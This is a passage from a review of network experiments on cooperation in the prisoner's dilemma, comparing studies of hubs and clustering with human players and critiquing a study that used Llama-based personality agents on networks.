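Generous players also had no positive effect beyond their direct neighbours. This appears to contradict a 2010 claim by James Fowler and Nicholas Christakis that cooperation can spread through three steps of a network. Suri and Watts point out that the 2010 claim came from an experiment where players joined new groups after every round, so its "steps" partly link a person's behaviour to their own past behaviour. If generosity affects only direct neighbours on a fixed network, a cooperative hub would still influence many people but would not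 start the wider spread seen in the simulations.

The table shows how directly each experiment bears on hubs and clustering.

| Experiment | Did it vary hubs? | Did it vary clustering? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues | Yes | Not separately | Same cooperation with and without hubs |
| Three lattices, compared by Grujić and colleagues | No | Yes, but along with payoffs, group size and number of neighbours | Low cooperation on all three |
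| Grujić and Lenaerts | No | No | Visible earnings affected choices but did not raise cooperation |
| Rand and colleagues | No | Not separately | High cooperation if the ratio exceeded the number of neighbours |
| Suri and Watts | No | Yes | No significant effect |

Only one of these experiments tested hubs, and only one isolated clustering. Neither result supports the claim that these features promote cooperation among people, but a single negative result for each is weak evidence, especially since the hubs in Aragón were small and their total earnings were hidden.

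Participants in all these experiments could not choose their neighbours. Grujić and colleagues note that cooperation does emerge in experiments where people can change partners often. People can then leave a defector, which is a different mechanism from hubs or clusters. It also differs from the random link changes in Antonioni and Tomassini's simulations, which did not depend on how anyone had behaved.

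### Language models on a network

In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) replaced the people with copies of a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, and prompted each copy to adopt one of the 16 Myers–Briggs personality types. Fifty of these agents played a prisoner's dilemma for 20 rounds on a Barabási–Albert network with an average degree of just under 4, choosing separately for each neighbour. Qiu counted the five best-connected agents, a tenth of the total, as hubs. In one condition, all five hubs had a sociable personality whose description included valuing "harmony and cooperation". In another, they had a commanding personality focused on success and efficiency. The table gives the average share of links on which both agents cooperated, including repeat runs and larger networks.

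| Network | Calculating hubs | Random personalities | Cooperative hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 agents, main run | 28.0% | 43.8% | 67.5% |
| 50 agents, second run | 36.8% | 56.5% | 70.4% |
| 50 agents, third run | 27.5% | 49.2% | 54.8% |
| 100 agents | 31.0% | 46.0% | 66.9% |
| 300 agents | 38.8% | 46.2% | 61.5% |

Qiu concludes that the hubs' personalities determine the outcome, but never gave the same personalities to an equal number of ordinary agents for comparison. By a rough calculation, at least two-fifths of the links involve one of the five hubs, so some of the effect also comes directly from the hubs' own choices. More importantly, the experiment does not test evolution by copying. The agents kept their personalities throughout and did not see what their neighbours earned, so strategies could not spread or die out according to how well they did. Agents did see each opponent's personality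 type and the share of their neighbours who had cooperated. When Qiu withheld that share, cooperation on the scale-free network fell from 42% to 23%, which suggests that the agents, like the students in Aragón, responded to what their neighbours did. Cooperation was usually higher on networks where everyone had four neighbours. Qiu attributes this to clustering, but those networks had a clustering coefficient of only 0.09, compared with 0.26 for the scale-free network.
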